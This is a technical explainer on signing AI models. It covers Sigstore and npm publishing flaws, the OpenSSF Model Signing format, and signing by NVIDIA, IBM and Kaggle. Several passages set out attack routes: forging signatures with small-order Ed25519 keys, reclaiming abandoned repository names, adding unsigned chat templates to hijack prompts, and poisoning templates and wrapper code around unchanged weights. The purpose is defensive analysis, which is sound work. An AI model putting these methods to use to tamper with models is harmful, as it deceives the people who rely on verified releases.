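Chainguard found the flaw with its AI testing product, Harness, which builds open-source projects inside isolated virtual machines without network access or credentials. An AI model probes the running software for weaknesses, and Harness replays each candidate in a fresh machine. An engineer reviews the confirmed weaknesses before the company contacts the maintainers. The flaw was in a dependency of another program, apparently the package-management library rattler. Chainguard will publish that program's own flaws separately.

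Chainguard argues that conventional tools miss this kind of interaction because they test one repository at a time. Chainguard sells the alternative, but its argument is plausible here because the fault appears only when someone considers the key check and the timestamps together.

The company reported the flaw on 22 November 2026. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for Go, Rust and Python the same day, and the public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on 3 December. The affected verifiers include Cosign and the libraries sigstore-go, sigstore-rust and sigstore-python.

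The model-signing library very probably inherited the flaw, because it relies on sigstore-python to check Sigstore signatures. This is an inference from how the library works, and nobody appears to have demonstrated the attack on a signed model. A company that verifies models should check its installed version of sigstore-python, since upgrading the model-signing library does not necessarily upgrade sigstore-python.

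Verifiers had to be fixed as well as Fulcio, because a thief who obtained a certificate and timestamp before 22 November could still use them against any verifier without the fix. Programs with a compiled-in copy of a Sigstore library need rebuilding, and a company with a private Fulcio has to update that too.

There are no public reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Somebody could search the public certificate log for traces, since the small-order keys are few and easy to recognise.

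### The abandoned names at npm

npm's Trusted Publishing uses OIDC tokens to control who may upload a package. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish it. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a token, and npm exchanges it for an upload credential that expires within minutes.

npm recorded the repository by name, in the form `owner/repository`. GitHub also gives every owner and repository a permanent number and puts both numbers in the token, but npm did not check them. If a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, somebody else could register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package.

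*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Bloom Security found the flaw and carried out the whole attack on its own package. The release had a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository. Because that repository had taken over the old name, a user who compared names would have seen no difference.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them, or several hundred each on average. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent numbers only until the repository first published a version. The packages at risk were therefore those whose maintainers had set up Trusted Publishing, never used it from that repository and then given up the name. Bloom says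 it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

The repair took much longer than Sigstore's. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June. GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later but did not announce the fix until 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless it publishes something within 48 hours, and the first publication binds it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement did not make clear whether configurations that had already published were also bound this way.

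### Reused names and signed models

A certificate for the lab's training job identifies the signer by a name such as this:

```
https://github.com/example-lab/training/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
```

Suppose the lab renames its GitHub account, and a stranger registers the old name, `example-lab`, and recreates the repository and the workflow. Fulcio would give the stranger a certificate with the same name and login provider as the lab's. If the company's verification settings still contained the old name, its software would accept the stranger's models as the lab's.

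GitHub offers some protection by retiring the name of any repository that had more than 100 clones in the week before its owner's account was renamed or deleted. But a lab's training repository may be internal and have hardly any clones, even if millions of people download the model.

npm's exemption for repositories that had already published has no equivalent here. npm keeps a record for each package and can tie it to a number on first use. A Sigstore verifier normally compares the name and the provider afresh each time, however many genuine models it has already accepted from that signer. Fulcio's certificates do have fields for GitHub's permanent numbers, so a careful company could require the right number as well as the right name. It could also reject any signature dated after the lab gave up the old name, which would leave the lab's earlier models valid.

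Other parts of the npm case do not apply to models. An attacker who claimed an npm repository's name could publish an update under the existing package name, and npm can automatically run a script from that update when users install it. Signing a model does not upload it, so the attacker would still have to break into the lab's account on the model hub or persuade users to download from somewhere else. Also, a safetensors file, unlike a pickle file, doesn't run code when it loads.

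BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a related attack in June that used a compromised maintainer account rather than an abandoned name. The attacker published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm that stole credentials. To do this, the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches and left the protected main branch alone. npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. Nobody checked the packages' provenance, which was valid and recorded the short-lived branches.

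The name in the lab's certificate ends with the branch, so a company would catch the same trick if it compared the complete name, but not if it accepted any name beginning with `https://github.com/example-lab/`.

### Stolen tokens compared with stolen keys

These failures do not make keyless signing worse than the long-lived key it replaces. The table compares what an attacker gains in each case.

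| What the attacker has | What they can sign | How long they can make new signatures | What a log shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived private key | Anything, as the key's owner | Until the key expires, or users learn that the owner has revoked it | Nothing, unless verifiers require log entries |
| OIDC token | Anything, as the account or workflow it names | About ten minutes per certificate | The certificate, and each signature if verifiers require entries |
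| OIDC token plus the Ed25519 flaw | The same | Indefinitely, against clients without the fix | The certificate and its odd key, and later forgeries if verifiers require entries |
| An abandoned repository name | Anything, as that repository's workflows | While the attacker holds the name and verifiers still expect it | Every certificate, with an unfamiliar repository number |

The less often an owner replaces a signing key, the longer a stolen copy stays useful. SecureDrop, which newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources, will replace its release-signing key in early 2027. The current key dates from 2021, so a thief who copied it in its first year could use it for about five years. SecureDrop keeps the key offline with trusted signers to prevent such a theft.

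An expiry date on the key helps only if verifiers enforce it. *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, records that sigstore-go before version 1.2.1 did not check timestamps against the validity period of a long-lived key that the signer managed without a certificate. OSV rates the flaw as low in severity, but the flaw removed the time limit on using a stolen key, much as the Ed25519 flaw did for a stolen token.

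An attacker who steals an ordinary token has only minutes to sign, so they need to have the tampered model, or at least its digests, ready. Those minutes are still enough to sign many manifests. Sigstore does not revoke individual Fulcio certificates, so after a theft each verifier has to be told which files or certificates to refuse.

The short limit also helps little if the attacker can keep obtaining new tokens. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) makes this point about Trusted Publishing, where the workflow's identity becomes the credential and an attacker who compromises the workflow can publish anything. The attacker may first get in through a long-lived secret stored elsewhere. In October, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) described an attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The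 attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to access GitHub tokens, then published a malicious release that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

Keyless signing has its biggest advantage after a theft. The owner of a stolen key generally cannot find out what the thief has signed with it, but a lab that signs without keys can check the logs for entries it doesn't recognize. These checks offer less protection than they seem to when a name has been reclaimed, because a lab that has moved to a new account has little reason to keep monitoring the old one.

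### Moving to other algorithms

By default, Sigstore signs with ECDSA, an older scheme, on the P-256 curve, so the lab in the example would probably never have used Ed25519. The lab was still exposed, because the thief chooses the key, and a weakness in any accepted algorithm puts every identity at risk.

Sigstore originally used ECDSA P-256 almost everywhere to avoid such problems. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes two years of work to allow alternatives, and warns of a flaw found with JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login credentials. Each token specifies the algorithm that protects it. Some libraries accepted "none" as the algorithm, so anyone could forge a token by leaving out the signature.

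Sigstore now offers a fixed list of suites, each pairing a signature algorithm with a hash function, such as Ed25519 with SHA-512. This prevents anyone from combining a strong signature algorithm with a broken hash. The verifier's configuration, not the signed file, determines which suites are acceptable. These rules address the JSON Web Token problem but could not have prevented the Ed25519 flaw, where the suite was permitted but the key was bad.

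Operators can restrict which signing algorithms Rekor accepts. Trail of Bits set up a private Rekor that accepted only ECDSA on the larger P-521 curve and 4096-bit RSA. It logged a P-521 signature and rejected one made with the default algorithm. A private Sigstore limited to ECDSA should have been immune to the Ed25519 flaw.

Trail of Bits wrote Go implementations of two post-quantum signature algorithms, LMS and ML-DSA, to show that the new design can support them. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. The difference is negligible next to 16 gigabytes of weights, but Rekor has to store a signature and a certificate for every entry.

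Every link has to change, which is the harder part. Trail of Bits concentrated on signers' keys, but an attacker with a quantum computer could instead forge Fulcio's signature on a certificate or GitHub's RSA signature on an OIDC token. The web is still making the same transition. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects Google's plan for quantum-resistant website certificates to reach production around the end of 2027.

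Switching to a new algorithm does not protect existing signatures. Trail of Bits writes that today's signatures will remain verifiable. Software will still be able to check them, but a valid ECDSA signature will prove little once anybody can forge one. The log could preserve some of the evidence, because its Merkle tree depends only on a hash function, and cryptographers expect SHA-256 to withstand quantum computers. If someone trustworthy signed the final root of an old log with a post-quantum algorithm before ECDSA was broken, an inclusion proof would still show that an entry predated the break. Verifiers would need software that supports such proofs. A lab with a few dozen released models would find it simpler to sign them all again.

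## The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Sigstore can sign any string of bytes, but a model is a folder of files, so signers and verifiers need an agreed way to reduce that folder to something they can sign and check. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the Open Source Security Foundation's signature format, provides one. It works with Sigstore and with older kinds of keys.

### Why existing methods fit models badly

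Software publishers usually sign either a whole package, such as an operating system disk image, or each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) argues that neither method suits a model.

If the lab in the running example signed each file separately, the company would have to fetch and check four signatures. All four could be valid even if the files did not belong together. An attacker who controlled the hub could combine the new weights with last year's chat template, which the lab also signed, and every check would pass.

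Signing the folder as a single package prevents this, but then nobody can check part of a model without having all of it. CoSAI points out that a hub may offer the same model in several file formats, such as safetensors and pickle, when the user needs only one. The largest models are also split into many files. According to Red Hat, in April 2025 Hugging Face recommended weight files of about 20 gigabytes and accepted none over 50. A model with 400 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 800 gigabytes, or 40 files of the recommended size. A server that runs only some of the layers may need only a few of those files.

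An OMS signature covers one manifest, which lists a digest for each file in the model's folder. The signature ties the files together, and the separate digests let a program check any file by itself.

Red Hat makes two further complaints about single-package signing that are less convincing. Hash functions read a file piece by piece, so verification does not require loading the whole model into memory, contrary to Red Hat's first complaint. The second complaint is that a small change forces the publisher to sign everything again, but with OMS, any change also produces a new manifest that needs a new signature. The digests of unchanged files stay the same, however, so a user can compare two manifests to see which files have changed.

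### From a 2023 prototype to a specification

The project's code repository, Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), dates from 23 August 2023. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer led the work. By July 2024, Mihai Maruseac of Google was testing several layouts for the signed statement. Version 0.3.0, a test release, introduced a new layout and dropped the others.

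Version 1.0 of the library came out on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) promised support for models of any format and size. On 25 June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) made the library's signature format a standard that other programs can implement.

Experimental signatures in the style of version 0.2 had reached production systems before a stable version was released, so Sigstore added code to version 1.0.1 that verifies them by reproducing the old behaviour "bug for bug".

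Version 1.1.0 added support for private Sigstore instances, the BLAKE3 hash function and hardware devices that hold keys. It also introduced a bug that made signing fail when a Python program used the default settings. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) fixed the bug on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest release in May 2026.

### Signing the four files

The library's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, describes hashing and signing as separate stages. The rule for ordering the files and combining their digests goes back to a prototype by Maruseac, in *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes*. For the lab's folder, the whole process looks like this:

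1. The lab points the library at the folder. The library skips files that belong to the version-control program git, and the lab can name other paths to skip. The signature file also has to stay out, since it cannot contain its own digest.
2. The library hashes each file, normally with SHA-256. For very large files it can hash shards instead, which are consecutive pieces of a file, so that several processors can share the work.
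3. It sorts the entries by filename, and the shards of one file by their starting position. Without a fixed order, two computers could get different results from the same folder.
4. It joins the digests in that order and hashes the result. This gives the root digest, a single value that stands for the whole model.
5. It writes the root digest and the manifest into an in-toto statement. (in-toto is a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain.)
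6. It signs the statement and puts both into a DSSE envelope. DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
7. It puts the envelope into a Sigstore bundle, adds the material needed for verification, and saves the bundle as `model.sig`.

In alphabetical order, the lab's files are `chat_template.jinja`, `config.json`, `model.safetensors` and `tokenizer.json`. If their digests are *d*1 to *d*4, and ‖ means joining two strings, the root digest is

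root = H(*d*1 ‖ *d*2 ‖ *d*3 ‖ *d*4)

Here is an abridged statement for this folder, with invented digests:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-model",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7d10c4..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { ... },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a41f09..." },
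      { "name": "config.json",         "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "05be72..." },
      { "name": "model.safetensors",   "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "c93d18..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",      "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "6e77ab..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `resources` list is the manifest. The `serialization` field holds the settings a verifier needs to repeat the hashing, such as whether the lab hashed files or shards. With shards, the weights would take up about 16 entries instead of one, because the default shard has been one gigabyte since version 0.3.0. The earlier default of one million bytes would have needed about 16,000. (In Maruseac's prototype, sharding also made empty files vanish from the manifest, because they have no pieces to hash.)

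Each layer of the finished file has its own job.

| Layer | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The name and digest of each file or shard | Identifies the files |
| in-toto statement | A subject (what the claim is about), a predicate (the details of the claim) and the predicate's type | Ties the claim to one model |
| DSSE envelope | The statement, its type and the signature | Keeps the signature with what it covers |
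| Sigstore bundle | The envelope and the verification material | Gives the verifier everything in one file |

The envelope deals with a small but awkward problem. Two programs can write the same JSON data with different spacing, and the bytes, and therefore the signature, would differ. DSSE signs the exact bytes of the statement, and the verifier checks those bytes before interpreting them. It also signs the type of the document and the length of each part. For a 900-byte statement, the signed string would be:

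```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 900 {"subject": ...}
```

The 28 is the length of the type's name. The signature covers the type, so an attacker cannot present the same bytes as another kind of document. hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* quotes the library code that builds this string and signs it with the lab's private key.

### Does the file list belong in the subject or the predicate?

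Published descriptions of OMS differ on where the file list goes. In the README for version 1.1.1, the statement's subjects are a list of file paths and digests, and Red Hat describes much the same layout. In the library's documentation, a custom predicate identifies the model's components instead.

The documentation is right that OMS puts the root digest in the subject and the file list in the predicate, as in the example above. García Veytia (2025), who proposed a command for printing a model's root digest, describes that digest as the attestation's subject, as does Ralph Bean of Red Hat (ralphbean) in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. The README probably describes a layout that the project abandoned before version 1.0.

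Maruseac (2024) tried that layout in the patch *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects* and explained its weakness there. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a verifier matches subjects purely by digest, and their names are optional. A general-purpose tool might therefore check only that the digest of each file on disk appears in the list. If an attacker deleted the chat template, the other three files would still pass. Swapping the names of two files would also go undetected, because both digests would still be in the list. In a folder with two sets of weights, one from before safety training and one from after, swapping their names would make a program load the wrong set.

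With the root digest as the only subject, such a tool has a single value to match, and deleting or exchanging files changes that value. The tool must compute it by OMS's rules, so García Veytia wanted a command for this. Putting the manifest in the predicate also lets the library name whichever hash function it used. Existing in-toto tools recognise only established hash functions, so the abandoned layout labelled every digest in the subject as SHA-256 and gave the actual method in an annotation.

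The root digest also has a gap, because Maruseac's prototype calculates it from the files' digests but not their names. Two of the test models hold the same 22 bytes under different filenames and have the same root. An attacker could rename `config.json` to `config.old` without changing the root, because the alphabetical order stays the same. Checking the OMS signature would still reveal the change, since the signature covers the whole statement, including the filenames. A verifier who relies on a separate attestation that identifies the model only by its root digest, such as a signed test result, should check the OMS signature as well, because the attestation alone would not reveal the change.

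### One changed byte, one extra file, one missing file

After checking the signature, the company's software hashes the company's copy of the model files with the recorded settings and compares the hashes with those in the signed manifest. It also recomputes the root digest from the signed list, so that a signer cannot list one model's files under another model's root digest.

Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. The table shows what verification reports with and without it.

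| Change to the folder | Normal check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of `chat_template.jinja` changes | Fails, because the digest differs | Fails |
| Somebody adds `extra.py` | Fails, because the manifest does not list it | Passes |
| Somebody deletes `config.json` | Fails, because a listed file is missing | Fails |
| Somebody renames `config.json` | Fails, with one file missing and one extra | Fails, because the old name is missing |

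Red Hat tried the third case by deleting `config.json` from one of IBM's Granite models, and got the message "Signature mismatch". The wording is misleading because the signature was still valid, but the folder no longer matched what had been signed. Since version 1.1.0, the error message also shows what differs.

The command-line tool in version 1.0 had a much worse fault. Sigstore disclosed in the release notes for version 1.0.1 that when verification failed, the tool then printed that it had passed and returned the exit code for success. A person might have noticed the contradiction, but an automated job normally checks only the exit code, so it would have deployed an altered model. Anyone who relied on such a job in the weeks after the launch should verify those models again.

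The library doesn't yet support everything the format allows. CoSAI recommends a manifest partly because users can verify just the components they use. But if a user downloads only the safetensors file from a folder with several formats, the normal check will fail because the other listed files are missing. Sigstore's release notes list an option for extra files but none for missing ones. CoSAI itself describes a signature as valid only if every component matches.

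A company can work around this by writing a program that verifies the signature, reads the manifest and checks only the files it is about to load. The company would then have to decide which missing files are harmless. If the chat template is missing and the serving software substitutes a default, the model may behave differently from the one the lab tested, even though every file the program checks is genuine.

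### A separate file, and a choice of keys

OMS uses a detached signature, which is stored in its own file beside the model. CoSAI considered putting the signature inside the model's files, but each file format would then need its own method, and new formats keep appearing. Maruseac and colleagues add that a detached signature lets people verify a model without modifying or repackaging it. A lab can also sign a model it released years ago without anyone having to download the weights again.

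However, a separate signature file is easy to lose. An attacker who alters the model on a hub can also delete `model.sig`. If the company's software accepts unsigned models, the attack succeeds without a forged signature. Software that expects a signature from the lab therefore has to reject a model without one.

The bundle has the same structure whether the lab signs with Sigstore, a certificate or a bare key (a key pair with no certificate). Maruseac and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to adopt OMS without replacing their existing keys and procedures. For example, a bank can keep using its own certificate authority, and a lab can keep signing with a private key that never leaves a hardware device. The library uses Sigstore by default.

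A verifier learns different things from each method, although the files look alike.

| Signing method | What the verifier supplies | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The signer's public key | Somebody with the matching private key signed the model |
| Certificate | An authority's root certificate | Somebody with a certificate from that authority signed it |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and login provider | Somebody logged in as that identity signed it, at a recorded time |

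The first two methods leave no entry in a public log. An OMS signature therefore does not guarantee the transparency described earlier, and a company that wants that transparency has to require Sigstore.

In the verification command that Maruseac and colleagues give for the certificate method, the user supplies a root certificate but not the signer's name. If that root belongs to a commercial authority with thousands of customers, a model signed by any of them could pass verification. The command is safe if the authority issues certificates only to people who may sign models, as a company's internal authority might. Otherwise, the user has to check the signer's name or the certificate's fingerprint separately. Version 1.0.1 added a way to display the fingerprint.

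When a model is signed with a bare key, the user must get the public key from somewhere other than the bundle. Early versions of the library stored the key in the bundle, but an attacker who replaces the signature can also replace a key stored beside it. The library now matches a hash of the key that the user supplies. It warns about older-style bundles and recommends signing those models again.

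### The alternatives that CoSAI passed over

OMS mostly combines existing parts. CoSAI also considered SPDX, C2PA and container images for describing the files, and COSE and PKCS#7 for holding the signature. Another option was Notary, a complete signing system for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

| Alternative | CoSAI's objection | What it does better |
|---|---|---|
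| SPDX, a standard for listing a product's software components | Does more than a signature needs | It is an international standard, and many companies already use it |
| C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media come from | Does more than a signature needs | It can describe a file's origin and editing history |
| Notary | Does not scale to large models, and needs Docker or similar tools | It fits into systems that already distribute software as containers |
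| COSE, a signature format based on the binary data format CBOR | Hard to implement and manage, especially in systems that do not use CBOR | It suits complex workflows that need strong security and interoperability |
| PKCS#7, an older signature format | Large signatures and slower processing | It has comprehensive features and suits the same complex workflows |

CoSAI's case for simplicity is reasonable. A programmer can read the manifest in an OMS file with ordinary JSON tools, and the envelope has only three fields. A format designed for more uses gives implementers more opportunities to make mistakes.

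The objections about size and speed are weaker. A PKCS#7 signature with its certificates typically takes only a few kilobytes, and a Sigstore bundle also carries a certificate and a log proof. It is also unclear why Notary would fail to scale. A Notary Project signature covers a short description of the artifact (its type, digest and size), so signing a large model takes no more work than signing a small one once the digest is known. CoSAI says in-toto does not scale to large models either, although OMS uses in-toto's statement format.

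The better argument against Notary is that most people who work with models keep them as plain folders, and to use Notary they would first have to package each one for a container registry. Companies that already distribute their models through a registry have a reason to prefer Notary. However, Securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified copy of the library, can sign models in such a registry and attach the signature there, so companies may not have to choose between the OpenSSF format and a container registry.

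CoSAI's recommendation also comes from people with a stake in OMS. Maruseac edited the paper, and Wickens of HiddenLayer and Sablotny of NVIDIA contributed to it. All three led the model-signing project. They know the format's requirements well, but the paper reports no measurements comparing the alternatives.

### Files that the signature leaves out

The main objection to OMS is that a model can pass verification even if the signature doesn't cover some of the files that determine its behaviour. Successful verification covers only the files in the manifest, and the signer decides which files to include.

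Suppose the lab expects to correct its chat template often and excludes `chat_template.jinja` from the signature to avoid signing again each time. Anyone who can write to the hub can then alter the template, and the model will still pass verification. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded the excluded paths and the verifier has skipped them automatically. The company no longer has to name those paths itself, so it may never learn that they were excluded.

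The list of exclusions is inside the signed statement, so an attacker cannot extend it. A company could check the list and reject any signature that excludes more than, say, the README and git's own files.

The option to ignore unsigned files creates a similar weakness on the verifier's side. People want it because harmless files often collect in a model's folder, and each one makes the normal check fail. IBM tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files before they verify its models. An added file can also be harmful. Some models keep the chat template inside another configuration file. If the loading software prefers a separate template when it finds one, an attacker can add one and take control of the prompt without changing any signed file.

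The same strictness affects attestations added later, such as a signed benchmark score that an outside tester might add to the folder months after release. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, Bean, again as ralphbean, argues that the model's signature should not cover such files, because every new attestation would then invalidate it. He writes that separate attestation files cause no problem, but the normal check would reject them as additions unless the verifier ignores unsigned files or names them as exceptions. He also proposed collecting all attestations in one growing file. In April 2026, in *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, he folded that work into another pending change.

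If the signature does not cover attestations, an attacker can delete them unnoticed. Bean answers that users can require the attestations they care about. This works for a record the user expects, such as a security scan that every model must have, but an attacker could still delete a warning that the user didn't know existed.

A publisher should not sign a model's weights alone. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng found that somebody can alter what users see by changing the templates, configuration files and wrapper code that prepare a model's input and process its output. They tested this on fifteen deployments of open and closed language and vision-language models, and a check of the weights would have passed in every case because the weights were unchanged.

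They propose treating such files as part of the release and protecting them as they would the weights. Signing and checking the whole release closes this gap for every file it contains, and OMS does so by default for everything in the folder except git's files. The finding is a reason not to sign only the weights or exclude templates for convenience, but it doesn't undermine the format itself.

As with PoisonGPT, verifiers still need to check the signer's identity, because the attacker in this scenario uploads the altered package as if it were the official release and could sign the complete folder themselves.

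Wrapper code often comes from outside the model's folder, such as from a sample notebook or a separate software package, so a signature on the folder doesn't cover it. The company in the example would need to verify that code separately, along with any prompt template in its own server's settings that overrides the lab's.

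## Three publishers that sign: NVIDIA, IBM and Kaggle

OMS specifies the layout of a signature but lets each publisher choose how to sign. NVIDIA uses its own certificate. IBM signed its Granite models through Sigstore until version 5.0, when it moved to a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tried signing on behalf of whoever uploads a model. The same library can check all these signatures, but the user has to trust different parties in each case.

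### NVIDIA: model and certificate from one source

According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each version with a private key just before publishing it. If somebody tampered with a model between training and packaging, NVIDIA would sign the altered files.

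Signed models have a "Signed" badge on their catalog page. Anyone who can alter the page can add the badge, so a careful user has to check the signature itself. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the procedure for users of NIM, the company's ready-made containers for serving models:

1. List the container's profiles (the configurations it can run) and note the 64-character ID of the one in use.
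2. Look up that ID in a file inside the container to find the matching version of the model in the catalog.
3. Download that version of the model.
4. Download its signature with a separate command.
5. Download NVIDIA's public certificate.
6. Run the model-signing library on all three.

The signature file has the misleading name `result.sigstore`. NVIDIA uses the certificate method, so Sigstore's certificate authority and log play no part.

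Step 5 is the weak point because the certificate comes from NGC's own web service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and verification would succeed. Linux Mint's users had the same problem with digests on a hacked website. A company can protect itself by saving the certificate and reusing that copy. The signature is more useful when an NVIDIA model arrives by another route, such as a mirror or a colleague's disk, because an attacker there cannot change the certificate that NGC serves.

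The procedure also has the user verify a separate download rather than the copy the container runs. NIM compares checksums of its own files automatically, but users have to check the signature themselves.

NVIDIA's example is Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not that Meta vouches for them. The version's tag, `bf16-tool-calling-fix`, suggests that somebody changed the files after Meta released them. If so, a signature by Meta on the original files would not match these.

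It is not entirely clear how much of the catalog NVIDIA signs. The verification guide says that all models published to NGC are signed, while the announcement mentions only models that NVIDIA publishes. NGC's command-line tool has a column showing whether a model has a signed version, which suggests that some models don't.

### IBM: from Sigstore to a commercial certificate

Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, announced that release as cryptographically signed. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, IBM has users verify the Sigstore signature with a single command, which has these parts:

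| Part of the command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `verify sigstore` | Selects the Sigstore method |
| `--signature model.sig` | Gives the location of the signature file |
| `--ignore-paths .git` | Skips git's own records, which differ from one copy to the next |
| `--ignore-paths .gitattributes` | Skips a settings file that tells git how to handle the large files |
| `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | Rejects the model unless this account signed it |
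| `--identity_provider`, with an address at `sigstore.verify.ibm.com` | Rejects the model unless IBM's login service vouched for the account |
| `.` | Checks the current folder |

Users first have to fetch the weights with Git LFS, an extension that keeps large files outside git and leaves a short text file in place of each. If they skip this step, the library hashes those text files instead of the weights, and verification fails.

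The command does not specify a private Sigstore instance, so it uses the public one, where Fulcio must accept IBM as a login provider. This means IBM runs the service that verifies its own signer's identity. A stranger could not sign as IBM because of a mistake at an outside login provider, but could by breaking into IBM's login service. The forged signature would leave a certificate in the public logs, where IBM could find it if it monitors them.

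The identity is a company account, whereas the lab in the running example signs as a training workflow. A valid signature shows that somebody logged in as Granite.Preview signed the files, but does not identify the person or the training job. (IBM's instructions also give the address once in lower case. A user who copies that version may see a genuine model rejected if the software compares the two strings exactly.)

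Granite 5.0 and later models need a different check, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*. The user downloads DigiCert's root certificate and runs the library's certificate method with an option that prints certificate digests, called fingerprints. The user then compares the three fingerprints with the ones on IBM's website. One presumably belongs to the DigiCert root and the other two to certificates stored with the signature.

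The switch seems to have happened around the start of September 2026. iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) reported on the last Sigstore-signed version on 26 August. IBM also used the new method for a forecasting model released on 9 September, the date of IBM Research's *IBM releases SOTA Granite Time Series PatchTST-FM-r2 model with commercial-friendly license* (2026). This estimate assumes that IBM signed both models on release. IBM gives no reason for the switch, but if the estimate is right, it was not a response to the Ed25519 flaw, which Chainguard reported in late November.

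Under the new method, users must verify the signer's identity themselves. The Sigstore command does this for them and fails if the wrong identity signed the model. The new command takes only DigiCert's root certificate, so users can distinguish IBM's signature from another DigiCert customer's only by the fingerprints. An automated job that checks only the exit code would miss the difference, so a company needs extra code to read and compare the fingerprints.

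IBM has also given up the public log entry, which could have revealed forgeries. In return, its users no longer depend on Sigstore's services and keys, and large companies are often more used to DigiCert. Unlike NVIDIA, IBM keeps the fingerprints separate from the models. The fingerprints are on its own website and the models are on Hugging Face, so an attacker would have to change both.

IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns of breaking changes. The new method is one of them, because a script written for Granite 4.2 will reject a genuine Granite 5.0. The script would also reject a model that an attacker had signed with another certificate, so the user has to consult IBM's website to tell the two cases apart.

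### Kaggle: the hub signs for the author

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's open-source security team developed with Kaggle. Authors upload a model with the usual tools, and the hub does the rest:

1. It checks that the account may publish for the organisation it claims to represent.
2. Acting as an OIDC provider, it vouches for the uploader's account.
3. It obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore and signs the model.
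4. It stores the signature with the model, and Sigstore logs the signing.
5. It verifies the signature and marks the model as signed.

The certificate identifies the uploader's Kaggle account, with Kaggle as the login provider. The uploader never handles a key and may not notice that the model is being signed.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between authors who sign their own packages and registries that sign what they receive. Registry signing is easier for authors, but users cannot detect changes made while the registry was handling the package. Kaggle's prototype has this weakness because Kaggle does the signing, even though the certificate names the author.

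An attacker who took over Kaggle's login service and signing code could sign a tampered model in any author's name, replace the original with it and leave the "signed" label in place. OpenSSF says users can verify signatures independently, either in a notebook hosted on the hub or with the library on their own computers. But the attacker could alter the notebook, and the library would accept the forgery because Sigstore would have issued a genuine certificate for it.

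Some protection would remain. The attacker would have to leave a certificate in Sigstore's log, where the author might find it, although authors who have never thought about signing are unlikely to look. A user who had saved the original signature could show that the model had changed. An attacker who got into Kaggle's storage but not its login or signing systems could not produce a valid signature.

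This still falls short of Google's 2023 aim of protecting users even after a break-in at the hub. Authors can fix this by signing before they upload, under a login that the hub does not control. When Sigstore launched the library, it suggested that hubs verify signed models and sign only those uploaded without a signature. Users would then have to know which authors sign their own models, because otherwise an attacker could remove an author's signature and have the hub sign the model instead.

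The access controls stop strangers from signing as Meta, but somebody can still open an account with a similar name, as Mithril Security did for PoisonGPT, and get the same "signed" label. Users may therefore still have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, although OpenSSF claims they no longer have to.

OpenSSF describes the work both as an integration and as an experiment. Kaggle does not appear to have made it a standard feature since.

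### The arrangements side by side

| | NVIDIA | IBM, up to Granite 4.2 | IBM, from Granite 5.0 | Kaggle prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | NVIDIA | IBM | IBM | Kaggle, for the uploader |
| When | Just before publication | IBM does not specify | IBM does not specify | During upload |
| What identifies the signer | NVIDIA's certificate | A company account and IBM's login provider | Certificate fingerprints | The uploader's Kaggle account |
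| Public log entry | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What a thief needs in order to sign | NVIDIA's private key, or access to its publishing process | A login to the Granite account | The private key behind IBM's certificate | A login to the uploader's account |

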